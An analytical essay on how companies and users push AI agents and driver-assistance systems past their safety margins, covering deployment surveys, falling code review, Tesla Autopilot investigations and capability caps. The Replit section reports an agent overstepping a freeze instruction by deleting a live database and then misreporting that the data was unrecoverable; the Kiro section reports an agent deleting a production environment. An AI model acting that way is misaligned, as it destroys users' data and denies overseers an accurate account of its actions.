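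## Do companies that deploy AI hold back or push?

Before any user gives an AI system a task, the company deploying it has already determined much of how hard the system will be pushed. Companies decide how many steps an agent may take alone, what it can change and who checks its work. Teams that build agents for customers or staff mostly report keeping these limits tight. But in software development, where managers can count output, human review has become less thorough as the volume of work has grown.

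### Short workflows with frequent human checks

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 agents that were in use or on trial. Of the 60 builders who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent takes at most 10 steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. Research prototypes took substantially more steps.

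Sixteen of the 20 teams gave their agents a fixed sequence of tasks. One agent, which helps clinicians get insurance approval, always looks up the patient's coverage, then checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It completes each task alone but can't change the sequence. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it confined the agent to an isolated test environment.

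Builders held back mainly because of concerns about reliability. A coding agent's mistakes often show up when somebody compiles or tests the software, but an insurance agent's mistake may go unnoticed until a patient's approval is late. Most teams therefore had people check the output, and some also restricted what the agent could change. For example, one agent that helps engineers investigate software failures can write a report but can't modify the live system.

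Builders also had little to gain from removing checks to save time. Two thirds of the surveyed agents could take minutes or longer to respond, and interviewed teams said agents this slow were still about ten times faster than people.

These limits don't prove that the agents had a wide margin. Builders still ranked reliability as their biggest development problem, so ten steps may have been close to what some agents could manage at the success rate their work required. The sample also favors successful agents, because Pan and colleagues searched, partly through their own professional networks, for agents that had reached real users. Their study ended in November 2025 and didn't follow the same teams over time, so it can't show whether builders loosened the limits when stronger models arrived. A new model doesn't always create a margin. Some teams kept older models running because newer ones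 could break their workflows.

*Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026), a smaller study based on interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies, found similar caution. Seven companies used AI in production mainly as an assistant, four gave agents bounded tasks such as reviewing code or analyzing logs, and one ran several agents together. People still checked the output at the five companies that had gone beyond assistants.

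Four of the 12 companies had experimental systems that did more than anything they used in production. One company in a safety-regulated industry had built agents that broke down possible malfunctions and rated their severity. Safety-related use required documented limits on a tool's behavior, and the company couldn't provide them for a system whose answers varied from run to run.

This resembles Anthropic's deployment overhang, but the companies held back largely because they couldn't verify the AI's work. With a cheap automatic checker they trusted, they might give AI much more work. Confidentiality rules also led some of them toward smaller models on their own computers, leaving less capability unused.

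Businesses report the same caution. In a Harvard Business Review survey covered by Fortune (2025), 43% of respondents trusted agents only with limited or routine operational tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised or noncore work. Many of these answers may describe intentions more than practice, since only 9% of the organizations had fully deployed agents.

The products often allow much more. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents the features of 30 agent products, lists five whose users can't easily steer the agent until it finishes. Six others, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and OpenAI's AgentKit, can run agents that start when an email arrives or a database changes, with no person involved during the task. So a company that now requires approval at every fifth step could often drop the requirement without buying or building anything new.

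### A mandate to double output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within 12 months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026.

| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
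|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share of pull requests that merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a reviewer's written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. He et al. describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that didn't merge rose from 9% to 15%. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before.

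The mandate seems to have mattered less than the tools. Output hardly changed when the company announced the target, but it rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept growing with use. Developers chose when to start, so the exact size of AI's effect is uncertain.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Of every 100 pull requests at the start, about 11 had no human review. By the end there were 310 for every original 100, and about 99 of those had no human review, a ninefold increase. The number that people did review also rose, from 89 to 211. The typical change grew from 35 lines to 61.

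Even a serious loss of review would barely have changed the revert rate, so the steady rate doesn't show that the company could do without the review it lost. Suppose a review with written comments catches half of the serious faults in a change, and nothing else catches any. If the share of changes that get such a review falls from 39% to 21%, the share of faults that get through rises from 80.5% to 89.5%. That is a relative increase of 11%, enough to raise a revert rate of 2% to about 2.2%, and ordinary variation could easily hide it.

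Reverts also reveal only the faults that somebody notices. A study by He and colleagues found no sign of extra bug fixes in the two weeks after an AI-written change merged, but its measures don't capture outages, undiscovered defects or code that becomes hard to maintain. Rasmussen's model predicts this kind of period without visible problems when people drop one layer of protection and the others still work.

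The company may also have lost very little protection. Automated reviewers may catch many of the faults that people used to catch, and newer models may make fewer of them. AI-written code was about as likely to get human review as other changes by the same developer in the same month, and it took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge, so reviewers weren't singling it out for lighter treatment. The company used up spare human attention, but we can't tell from the study how much safety that attention had provided.

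This was one company with an unlimited budget for AI tools, so its experience may be unusual. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code repositories from 224 organizations, most of them AI developers. Throughout the period, humans reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no detectable AI use, and the rate for those with AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap is smaller than the fall He and colleagues found.

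Review depth fell much further. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had dropped to 36% of their early-2024 level on pull requests that used AI and to 46% on the rest. Undetected AI use could explain part of the second drop. Longer changes could also lower the rate even if reviewers wrote as many comments on each one. Still, a company that tracks only whether somebody reviewed a change could miss most of this decline.

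### Microsoft's rollout and internal usage targets

Microsoft's experience suggests that colleagues can encourage AI use without a formal target. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) covers tens of thousands of the company's engineers between January and April 2026, as Claude Code and the command-line version of GitHub Copilot spread among them. Early adopters merged about 24% more pull requests than the researchers estimated they would have without the agents, and the gain didn't clearly fade over the four months.

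Engineers were much more likely to try the Copilot agent if people around them already used it. The odds were about three times as high if more than a quarter of the colleagues under the same senior manager had used it recently, and 82% higher if the engineer's direct manager had. Murphy-Hill and colleagues note that managers may have explicitly or implicitly instructed engineers to use it, but also that similar people tend to work together.

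Some engineers said they had taken on harder work. One reported making "larger changes that I never would have taken on in the past", such as splitting a huge test project into five files. If many others did the same, engineers used part of the agents' capability for more ambitious tasks. But the comments come from people who had attended a company event about agents, and the study didn't measure how difficult the tasks were or how often the finished code failed. Splitting up a test project may also be tedious for a person without being hard for an agent. The researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot.

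Other companies have pushed AI use harder. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite Shopify, which made effective AI use "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and Coinbase, which dismissed engineers who didn't adopt the tools. At Meta, a dashboard ranked employees by how many tokens (the units of text that models process) they used. According to a Fortune report that Murphy-Hill and colleagues quote, the highest-ranked person averaged 281 billion tokens in 30 days, which could have cost Meta over $1.4 million. Amazon also had an internal target for AI use, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

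A target for how much employees use AI doesn't necessarily push the system toward its limit, because they can meet it with easy or pointless tasks. Tokens are also a poor measure of work done. At the company He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code per developer rose about 20-fold in nine months, while pull requests rose about 1.7-fold. The greater risk is that a target gives engineers a reason to use an agent for a task even when they've decided it isn't reliable enough.

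### Replit's agent and a live database

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. The agent made unauthorized changes, overwrote code and invented data, but after eight days he was still positive about it, Tom's Hardware reports. On the ninth day, he discovered that it had deleted a live company database while under instructions not to change anything.

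The database held records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. The agent wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back. In a post quoted by Dhaka Stream, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied that a development agent had deleted production data, which "should never be possible". He also said that users could restore a project from backups with one click. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described this feature.

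The agent fell short by breaking a clear instruction and then giving a false account of the damage. It also had more access than it needed. It could have developed the app with a copy of the database, and Lemkin would then have lost little more than time from the same mistake. The freeze evidently didn't block the agent's commands, so it protected the data only as long as the agent obeyed.

It is less clear that anyone had used up a margin. There may never have been much of one, because the tool Lemkin was trying out could reach live data within days of his starting. But he continued after a week of warnings, and SFist reports that he kept using Replit after the deletion because of what he called "mega improvements".

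### The Kiro outage at Amazon

In December 2025, an outage hit AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending, in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China. The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the incident, reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that the agent chose to delete and re-create the environment it was working on. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* reports both this account and Amazon's denial that AI caused the outage. The Japanese technology site @IT adds that Kiro was using an operator's permissions to fix a minor bug, and that the outage lasted 13 hours.

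In its public reply, Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It called the event extremely limited, said no customers had inquired about it, and denied the newspaper's claim of a second incident affecting AWS. Amazon also told TechRadar that users have to configure which actions Kiro can take.

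The two accounts are compatible on the main point. Amazon disputes what caused the outage but doesn't say in its reply who or what made the damaging change. If Kiro did delete a production environment to fix a minor bug, it made a poor choice, and its permissions let that choice cause an outage. Narrower access would have prevented the damage even with the same agent. A more capable agent might have chosen a safer fix, but nobody could have relied on that.

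Amazon then made peer review mandatory for production access, which suggests that one engineer's permissions had previously been enough, at least in this part of the company. Neither account shows whether Amazon had relaxed its controls because earlier work with Kiro went well, so the outage is better evidence of excessive access than of people gradually using up a safety margin.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

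Customers may also want permission for uses that a developer considers beyond its models' abilities. In early 2026, the US Department of Defense asked to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted to keep excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. Its contracts with the Department had never included either use.

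Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the request on February 26. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he objected to mass surveillance mainly because it was incompatible with democratic values, and to fully autonomous weapons mainly because leading AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. He accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical for national defense, and said the Department had not accepted an offer of joint research to improve reliability.

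The Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in developing weapons that operate without human involvement. He said Anthropic would lose its partnership with the Pentagon and be designated a supply chain risk unless it allowed all lawful uses by the next afternoon, as quoted in ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*.

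On February 27, President Trump announced that the government would remove Anthropic from all federal systems, and the Secretary of War announced the designation. The Pentagon's deal with OpenAI also became public. Anthropic received formal notice on March 4 and said the next day that it would go to court (Amodei 2026, *Where things stand with the Department of War*).

The courts have since split, because the Department had acted under two different laws. On August 27, a federal court in California struck down the designation under one of them and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the other law, 2–1. It concluded that the Department had acted because Anthropic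 refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy (Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). By mid-November, Anthropic had challenged that ruling, but the Department could still exclude its products from defense contracts.

Both sides argued from reliability. Anthropic saw its restriction as protection against the mistakes a model might make in selecting and attacking targets. The Department saw it as a risk, because Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and people could die as a result. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court found the Department's concern reasonable. The Department had presented evidence that Claude once refused to answer researchers' questions at a government agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential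 operation would violate its terms of use.

The dispute was about who could set Claude's limits, and it doesn't show that the military ran Claude beyond them. Anthropic's statement gave no error rates, so outsiders can't use it to judge how far the models fell short. The dispute does show that a developer can suffer serious consequences for refusing a use, and that refusing may not prevent that use, because the customer can turn to another supplier.

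### Weighing incidents against surveys

The Replit and Kiro cases became news because something went wrong, so they can't show how often companies give agents too much access. The Copilot study by Liu and colleagues covered 13.5 million sessions in one week. If one in a million had deleted a live database, there would have been 13 or 14 cases, most of which would probably never have been reported in the news. Two famous incidents are consistent with either a very low accident rate or a much higher one that companies mostly don't disclose.

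Surveys probably make companies look more careful than they are. Builders have a reason to sound responsible when they describe their own safeguards, and a team that gave its agent broad access without much thought may be less willing to discuss it with researchers. Surveys are still better evidence of ordinary practice than accident reports, because they include agents that never caused a notable accident.

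A limit on an agent's steps protects people only if somebody pays attention when the agent stops. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the testers blocked a dangerous command only 13.6% of the time, @IT reports. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Stopping an agent every five steps could therefore make supervision less effective than stopping it rarely, if the frequent requests tire the reviewer.

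Cautious builders and hurried software teams may differ because of the kind of work they do. A software company can test code automatically, so it produces more by cutting human review and may see no harm for months. The insurance agent's builders have no such test and depend on experts to check its work. If that difference explains their caution, the caution could fade as automated checks spread to other fields, even if those checks catch fewer mistakes than the people they replace.

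## What do driver-assistance systems show?

Cars offer the longest public record of people relying on automation beyond its limits. Carmakers specify where a driver-assistance system should work, the driver has to supervise it, and public agencies investigate serious crashes. Researchers have also filmed drivers from their first day with such a system, recording how their supervision changes as they get used to it.

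A driver-assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, controls a car's speed and steering while the driver watches the road and takes over when the system makes a mistake. Such systems are Level 2 on the industry's scale of automation from 0 to 5. A self-driving system does all the driving itself. A Level 4 system does so only in certain conditions or places, such as a city center, according to *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit. Waymo's driverless taxis are Level 4.

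Volvo says in the owner's manual that Pilot Assist, another Level 2 system, is mainly for long highway trips in evenly flowing traffic. But *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) notes that the software doesn't confine the system to those roads. A driver who turns it on in a winding suburban street is using it outside its operating domain, and its good record on highways is weak evidence of how it will perform there.

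### Autopilot's early crashes

In 2016, Joshua Brown died in Florida when his Tesla, running on Autopilot, hit a truck crossing the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed the truck driver for failing to yield and Brown for relying too much on the automation. It also found that the car's design allowed "prolonged disengagement from the driving task" (Cars.com, *'Operational Design' Played Role in Tesla Model S Crash*). The board can't order recalls, but it recommended that carmakers tighten restrictions on the use of such systems. Two years later, Tesla still hadn't replied (Fortune, 2019).

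After another Tesla crash, in Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, the NTSB was more explicit, listing Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot to the conditions it was built for as a contributing cause, according to Engadget's *NTSB criticizes Tesla Autopilot design in Model 3 crash report* (2020).

Using driver assistance only on highways doesn't protect a driver who has stopped watching the road. In March 2018, Walter Huang's Tesla left its lane on a California highway and hit a barrier, killing him. CollisionWeek (2020) reports that the NTSB attributed the crash to Autopilot's limitations, Huang's overreliance on it, and his distraction, probably by a phone game.

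Huang knew about this limitation. *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says*, in The Nation (Thailand), reports that he had told relatives Autopilot had steered wrongly at the same place several times, and that he had corrected it there days before the crash. Rasmussen hoped people would work more safely if they could see where the boundary was. Huang's death is only one case, but it suggests that knowing the boundary may not be enough if the automation gives people little to do.

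Tesla said the crash could only have happened if Huang wasn't paying attention. If that is right, his attention was the only protection left at a spot where Autopilot had repeatedly failed.

### NHTSA's review of 956 crashes

The road-safety regulator NHTSA, which can order recalls, began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after 11 crashes into vehicles at emergency scenes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes its review of 956 crashes from 2018 to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. The agency excluded 377 because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot wasn't fully on, or there was too little evidence.

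In 211 of the remaining 579 crashes, the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. These crashes killed 14 people and injured 49. In another 145, the car lost its grip on a slippery road. In 111, the driver seemed to have switched off the automatic steering by accident while the cruise control stayed on.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, including 19 where it was visible for at least ten. In crashes where the agency could reconstruct the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Yet these drivers had been passing Autopilot's attention checks.

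When NHTSA closed its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, it concluded that Tesla had combined a permissive system with weak driver monitoring. This created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, NHTSA wrote. The agency also criticized the name "Autopilot" and a design that discouraged drivers from helping to steer. Autopilot's lane centering switched off when a driver adjusted the steering, while the competing systems NHTSA tested paused and then resumed by themselves.

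The review is good evidence that the monitoring was inadequate, because drivers could pass its checks and still fail to react to something in plain view. But it doesn't show that Autopilot made crashes more common. The 211 frontal crashes would be one per 9.5 million miles if owners drove 2 billion miles on Autopilot during those years, or one per 47 million if they drove 10 billion. Attentive drivers would have avoided many of these hazards, so most drivers in a collection of crashes will be inattentive even if inattentive drivers are rare on the road.

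### Tesla's crash-rate claims

Tesla has long responded to criticism by citing the miles driven on Autopilot. After a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine in California in 2018, the company said owners had driven billions of miles with the system on and pointed to its own quarterly safety data (BBC's *Tesla Autopilot design 'led to' crash*). A crash rate is the right kind of evidence, but Tesla's has several problems.

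NHTSA found that the crashes Tesla learns of automatically are mostly those that set off an airbag or a similar device. Airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes in the US. Comparing Tesla's crash rate with the rate of all police-reported crashes could therefore make Teslas look more than five times safer than other cars, even if they crash just as often.

Comparing Teslas with Autopilot on and off avoids that problem but adds another, because drivers use Autopilot mainly on highways, which are safer per mile. Suppose cars crash once per million miles on highways and three times per million on other roads, whether or not Autopilot is on. If 90% of Autopilot miles and 40% of miles driven without it are on highways, the crash rate per mile will be 45% lower with Autopilot on, even though Autopilot prevents no crashes.

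Comparisons with other carmakers can be unfair to Tesla. Most of its competitors told NHTSA that they rely mainly on customers to report crashes, so Tesla may have more crashes on record partly because its cars report them. NHTSA therefore didn't base its conclusion on crash counts alone.

### The December 2023 recall

Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but agreed to a recall that updated the software in 2,031,220 cars. The update made warnings more prominent and added checks when drivers used automatic steering off controlled-access highways. A driver who repeatedly ignored the warnings would lose access to the feature for a week.

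By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8%, had received the remedy (NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026)). In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked, citing 20 further crashes and its own tests of updated cars. Part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it (NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024)). In its tests, the agency could find no difference in when the warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

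The 20 crashes don't show whether the recall made these crashes less frequent. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same three types in the last year of its earlier review, or roughly 17 a month. Twenty in the four and a half months after the recall is a much lower rate, but the two counts aren't directly comparable, because cars received the update at different times, some reports arrive late, and nobody outside Tesla knows how many miles the updated cars drove on Autopilot.

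### A month with Autopilot

Crash files cover only the trip that ended in the crash, so they don't show how drivers change with experience. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) studied this by lending Tesla Model 3s to 14 people who had never used a Level 2 system and recording them for a month. The participants drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles.

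The cars monitored attention with a sensor that detected whether the driver was turning the wheel slightly. If it detected nothing for a while, a message appeared with a flashing blue light. A driver who didn't respond within about 15 seconds heard a tone, then more tones. If the driver still didn't respond, the car slowed down and locked them out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
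|---|---|---|
| First warnings per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Warnings that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

Drivers seem to have learned the timing of the warnings rather than become more attentive. They triggered more first warnings but ended them before they escalated. Some nudged the wheel with a knee. Around the first warnings, the share of time with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the fourth, and the share spent on activities unrelated to driving rose by 9 points. Once a warning stopped, drivers took their hands off again about a second sooner than at the start.

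In response to the harsher penalties, drivers learned to avoid lockouts. But they could do this by moving the wheel, even without looking at the road. The sensor also gave many needless warnings. The driver already had a hand on the wheel in about half of the first warnings for which the video was clear enough to tell.

The study is limited because 12 of the 14 participants were men and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. Mueller and colleagues also analyzed behavior only during the warnings and in the ten seconds before and after them, so they couldn't measure attention over whole trips. The participants were also new to the car itself. Still, the study compares how the same people supervised the system at two different times, which crash counts can't show.

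Another research team studied 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off, drawn from about 500,000 miles of driving. InsideEVs reports that the drivers looked away from the road more while Autopilot was on. Part of that difference may be because people switch the system off when something ahead needs their attention.

### Volvo drivers before and after an upgrade

Reagan and colleagues came closer to testing how people respond when a system improves. They lent two Volvos to 29 people for four weeks each, and Volvo happened to update the software twice during the study. The first update stopped the automatic steering from cutting out on some stretches of road. The second added more urgent warnings when drivers took their hands off the wheel.

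All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more with Pilot Assist than without it. The two groups that drove before the new warnings became more distracted in the second half of their month. From the start, the group that drove after both updates was distracted more than 30% of the time when using Pilot Assist, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024).

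If drivers had offset the benefit of the better steering by paying less attention, the second group should have been more distracted than the first. But over all their highway driving, with and without Pilot Assist, the first group spent 13.4% of its time on distracting tasks and the second spent 11.8%. The third group, which had the stronger warnings, spent 22.6%. The warnings may not have caused the increase, because the researchers also recruited and trained this group differently. Its members were required to be frequent highway drivers, and their training emphasized the system's benefits. Reagan said the team couldn't attribute the differences to the software.

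In an earlier IIHS study, 10 Volvo drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel while using Pilot Assist after a month as they were at the beginning (IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020)). In the later study, drivers had both hands off the wheel less than 1% of the time overall, so even a 17-fold rise can mean few extra minutes. According to the same 2020 article, neither field tests nor insurance claims had shown a safety benefit from adding lane centering to cruise control that keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Lane centering may have no safety benefit, or drivers may have offset it by paying less attention.

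### Supervised self-driving in 2026

Tesla now sells a more capable system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which also handles city streets and traffic lights. It is still Level 2, so the driver remains responsible. Since 2024, Tesla has monitored FSD drivers mainly with a cabin camera that tracks their face and eyes, and US drivers may keep their hands off the wheel at any speed.

A camera that monitors the driver is harder to fool than a steering-wheel sensor, which can be satisfied with a nudge of the knee. But Tesla says in its manual that camera monitoring doesn't work in poor light, when something covers the lens or when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). Owners have posted videos of themselves sleeping and playing games while the car drives, according to Lambert's *Tesla owners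 are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (2026). The videos show that people can defeat the monitoring, but not how many do.

Tesla has also begun to demand less supervision from drivers. UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring* reports that the company recently relaxed its reminders to US drivers. When an owner asked in December 2025 whether drivers could text while using FSD, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that it depended on the surrounding traffic. Texting while driving is illegal in 49 states. If FSD has improved, Tesla is letting drivers use some of that improvement to pay less attention to the road.

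In September 2026, Tesla began giving cars a safety feature that can switch FSD on by itself to avoid a collision, for example when the driver is reaching into the back seat (Teslarati's *Watch Tesla's "guardian angel" FSD feature take over for collision evasion* (2026)). Drivers who expect the feature to prevent a crash may watch the road even less, much as Munich's taxi drivers drove less cautiously with anti-lock brakes.

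NHTSA is conducting two major investigations of FSD. One concerns whether the system detects when glare, dust or fog has blinded its cameras, and whether it warns the driver in time. The agency opened it in October 2024 after four crashes, and in March 2026 upgraded it to cover about 3.2 million cars, citing nine crashes, one of them fatal. This investigation tests the operating domain, because fog can put a car outside its domain even if it stays on the same road. The other investigation, opened in October 2025, covers more than 50 reports of traffic violations.

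Individual crashes remain hard to interpret. In July 2026, the NTSB confirmed that a driver had overridden FSD in a fatal crash (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). In October, a Tesla drove through a closed section of a California freeway and seriously injured two police officers in their parked car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators hadn't confirmed that FSD was on. When another Tesla crossed a median and killed a man, Tesla reported that driver assistance was engaged, but the public version of its data was redacted (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*).

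European regulators are stricter. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, gave FSD provisional approval in April 2026. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that Tesla renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe after Germany called the name misleading, but kept the old name in the US. RDW has since approved an update that warns drivers earlier and requires hands on the wheel above 130 km/h. Drivers must separately confirm a maximum speed above the one the system displays. An EU-wide vote could come in December at the earliest. Tesla will then have similar technology running under different levels of supervision on two continents. If Tesla published comparable crash and mileage data, they could reveal a lot about supervision.

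### Systems that work only on approved roads

Some carmakers enforce part of the operating domain in software by blocking hands-free driving on roads they haven't approved, which is close to what the NTSB wanted from Tesla. General Motors said in 2022 that owners could use Super Cruise on 400,000 miles of North American roads (Carrier Management). Ford's BlueCruise allows hands-free driving only on selected highways. The disadvantage is that drivers can't use the hands-free mode on an unapproved road even if it would work well there.

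Two fatal crashes in early 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, show the risks that remain when a driver-assistance system is limited to certain roads. In each, a Ford using BlueCruise hit a stationary vehicle at highway speed. The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol, was probably distracted by a phone and was going about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. The NTSB blamed drivers' overreliance on the system in both cases and found that Ford's driver monitoring didn't effectively prevent distraction. It also criticized Ford for letting drivers set the cruise control up to 20 mph above the limit and turn off automatic emergency braking.

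Ford replied that nobody had found a defect or equipment failure in BlueCruise, according to Collision Repair Mag. That is compatible with the NTSB's criticism that the system had allowed dangerous use while working as designed. The approved map restricted where drivers could use BlueCruise, but it didn't stop them from speeding or looking away from the road. In the announcement of its findings, the NTSB asked Ford to address speeding and attention, and asked the government to set performance standards for all carmakers.

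Waymo goes further by removing the human driver. It began in part of the Phoenix area and later opened service in other cities. Passengers can't send the car outside its service area or weaken its supervision by looking at their phones. This makes the taxi less useful, because it won't take them to a town it doesn't serve. The pressure to use up the margin shifts to Waymo, which earns more from a larger service area and decides when its cars are ready for one.

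No well-controlled comparison shows whether either kind of restriction improves safety. Researchers would need crash rates from the same kinds of road, with the same reporting rules and similar drivers, to tell whether approved-road systems prevent crashes. The argument for these systems is narrower: people can't overuse a feature on a road where it won't turn on.

### From cars to AI agents

The attention warnings closely resemble the approval prompts in coding agents. A driver can nudge the wheel without looking at the road, just as a programmer can approve a command without reading it. In both cases, the software records an action meant to show supervision, and people learn to perform it with less and less attention.

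Drivers' behavior is weaker evidence of how people choose tasks, and we can learn little from it about how far people will go in handing over longer work. A commute stays the same length even as the car improves, so drivers can use up the added safety margin mainly by paying less attention, going faster or using the system on harder roads. A programmer can similarly review an AI system's work less, but can also give it a one-week project instead of a one-hour job.

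Drivers also often have less time than programmers to correct a system's mistakes. A driver may have five seconds to notice a stopped truck, while a programmer can often review a change the next day and undo it. Lapses of attention should therefore do less harm in programming, unless the agent can delete live data.

An approved-road restriction is harder to copy for AI agents. A car can check its position against a map before it lets the driver turn the system on. An operator can similarly block an agent's access to a database, but software has no equivalent way to check in advance whether "fix the login bug" will take nine minutes or eight hours. When an agent exceeds its limits, the failure may also be harder to investigate than a car crash, because the only evidence may be a wrong number in a spreadsheet.

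## Can capability itself be capped?

A developer can protect a safety margin by restricting the AI system instead of its users. Such a restriction is a capability cap if it limits what the system can or will do, whoever asks. Developers released several capped systems in 2026, mainly to keep them from helping criminals. Caps might also stop honest users from giving a system work it can't do reliably, but most existing methods would need major changes first.

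### Six kinds of cap

| Cap | What it restricts | Who can lift it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release a weaker model | Everything the stronger model does better | The developer | All users lose the stronger model's help |
| Withhold a capability from the public version | One kind of work, such as writing cyberattacks | The developer, often for vetted users | Honest specialists lose it too |
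| Pass some requests to a weaker model | Requests that a filter flags | The developer, by adjusting the filter | Wrongly flagged requests get weaker answers |
| Sell one model under different safeguards | Whatever the customer's tier excludes | The developer, after vetting the customer | Vetting takes time and shuts some people out |
| Publish a rating below what tests show | Only what users believe | Anyone who tests the system | Believers leave useful capability idle |
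| Train the model to stop or ask when unsure | Tasks the model doubts it can do | Usually the user, by telling it to go on | Needless interruptions |

### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Anthropic at first released its strongest class of model, Mythos, only to selected partners, while the public got weaker models. In June 2026, it launched a public version called Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model, but that Fable routes riskier requests on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

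The current versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also share identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable's cybersecurity filter. A small detector checks the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block it. In Anthropic's tests of cyber skills, the filter triggered so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 built a working attack on a stripped-down part of the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 attempts.

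Users can't lift the block. If they turn off the automatic switch to a weaker model, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The filter also checks files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger it. Vetted life scientists can apply for access to Mythos 5.1 with looser biology safeguards, and Anthropic plans to offer similar access to cybersecurity professionals.

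The biology filter shows how much useful work a broad cap can block. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company knowingly launched Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions, because perfecting the filter first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In August, a more precise version cut biology-related switches by about 85%. Fable still can't do professional drug development, because the filter blocks work such as molecular design that could be used for either medicine or weapons.

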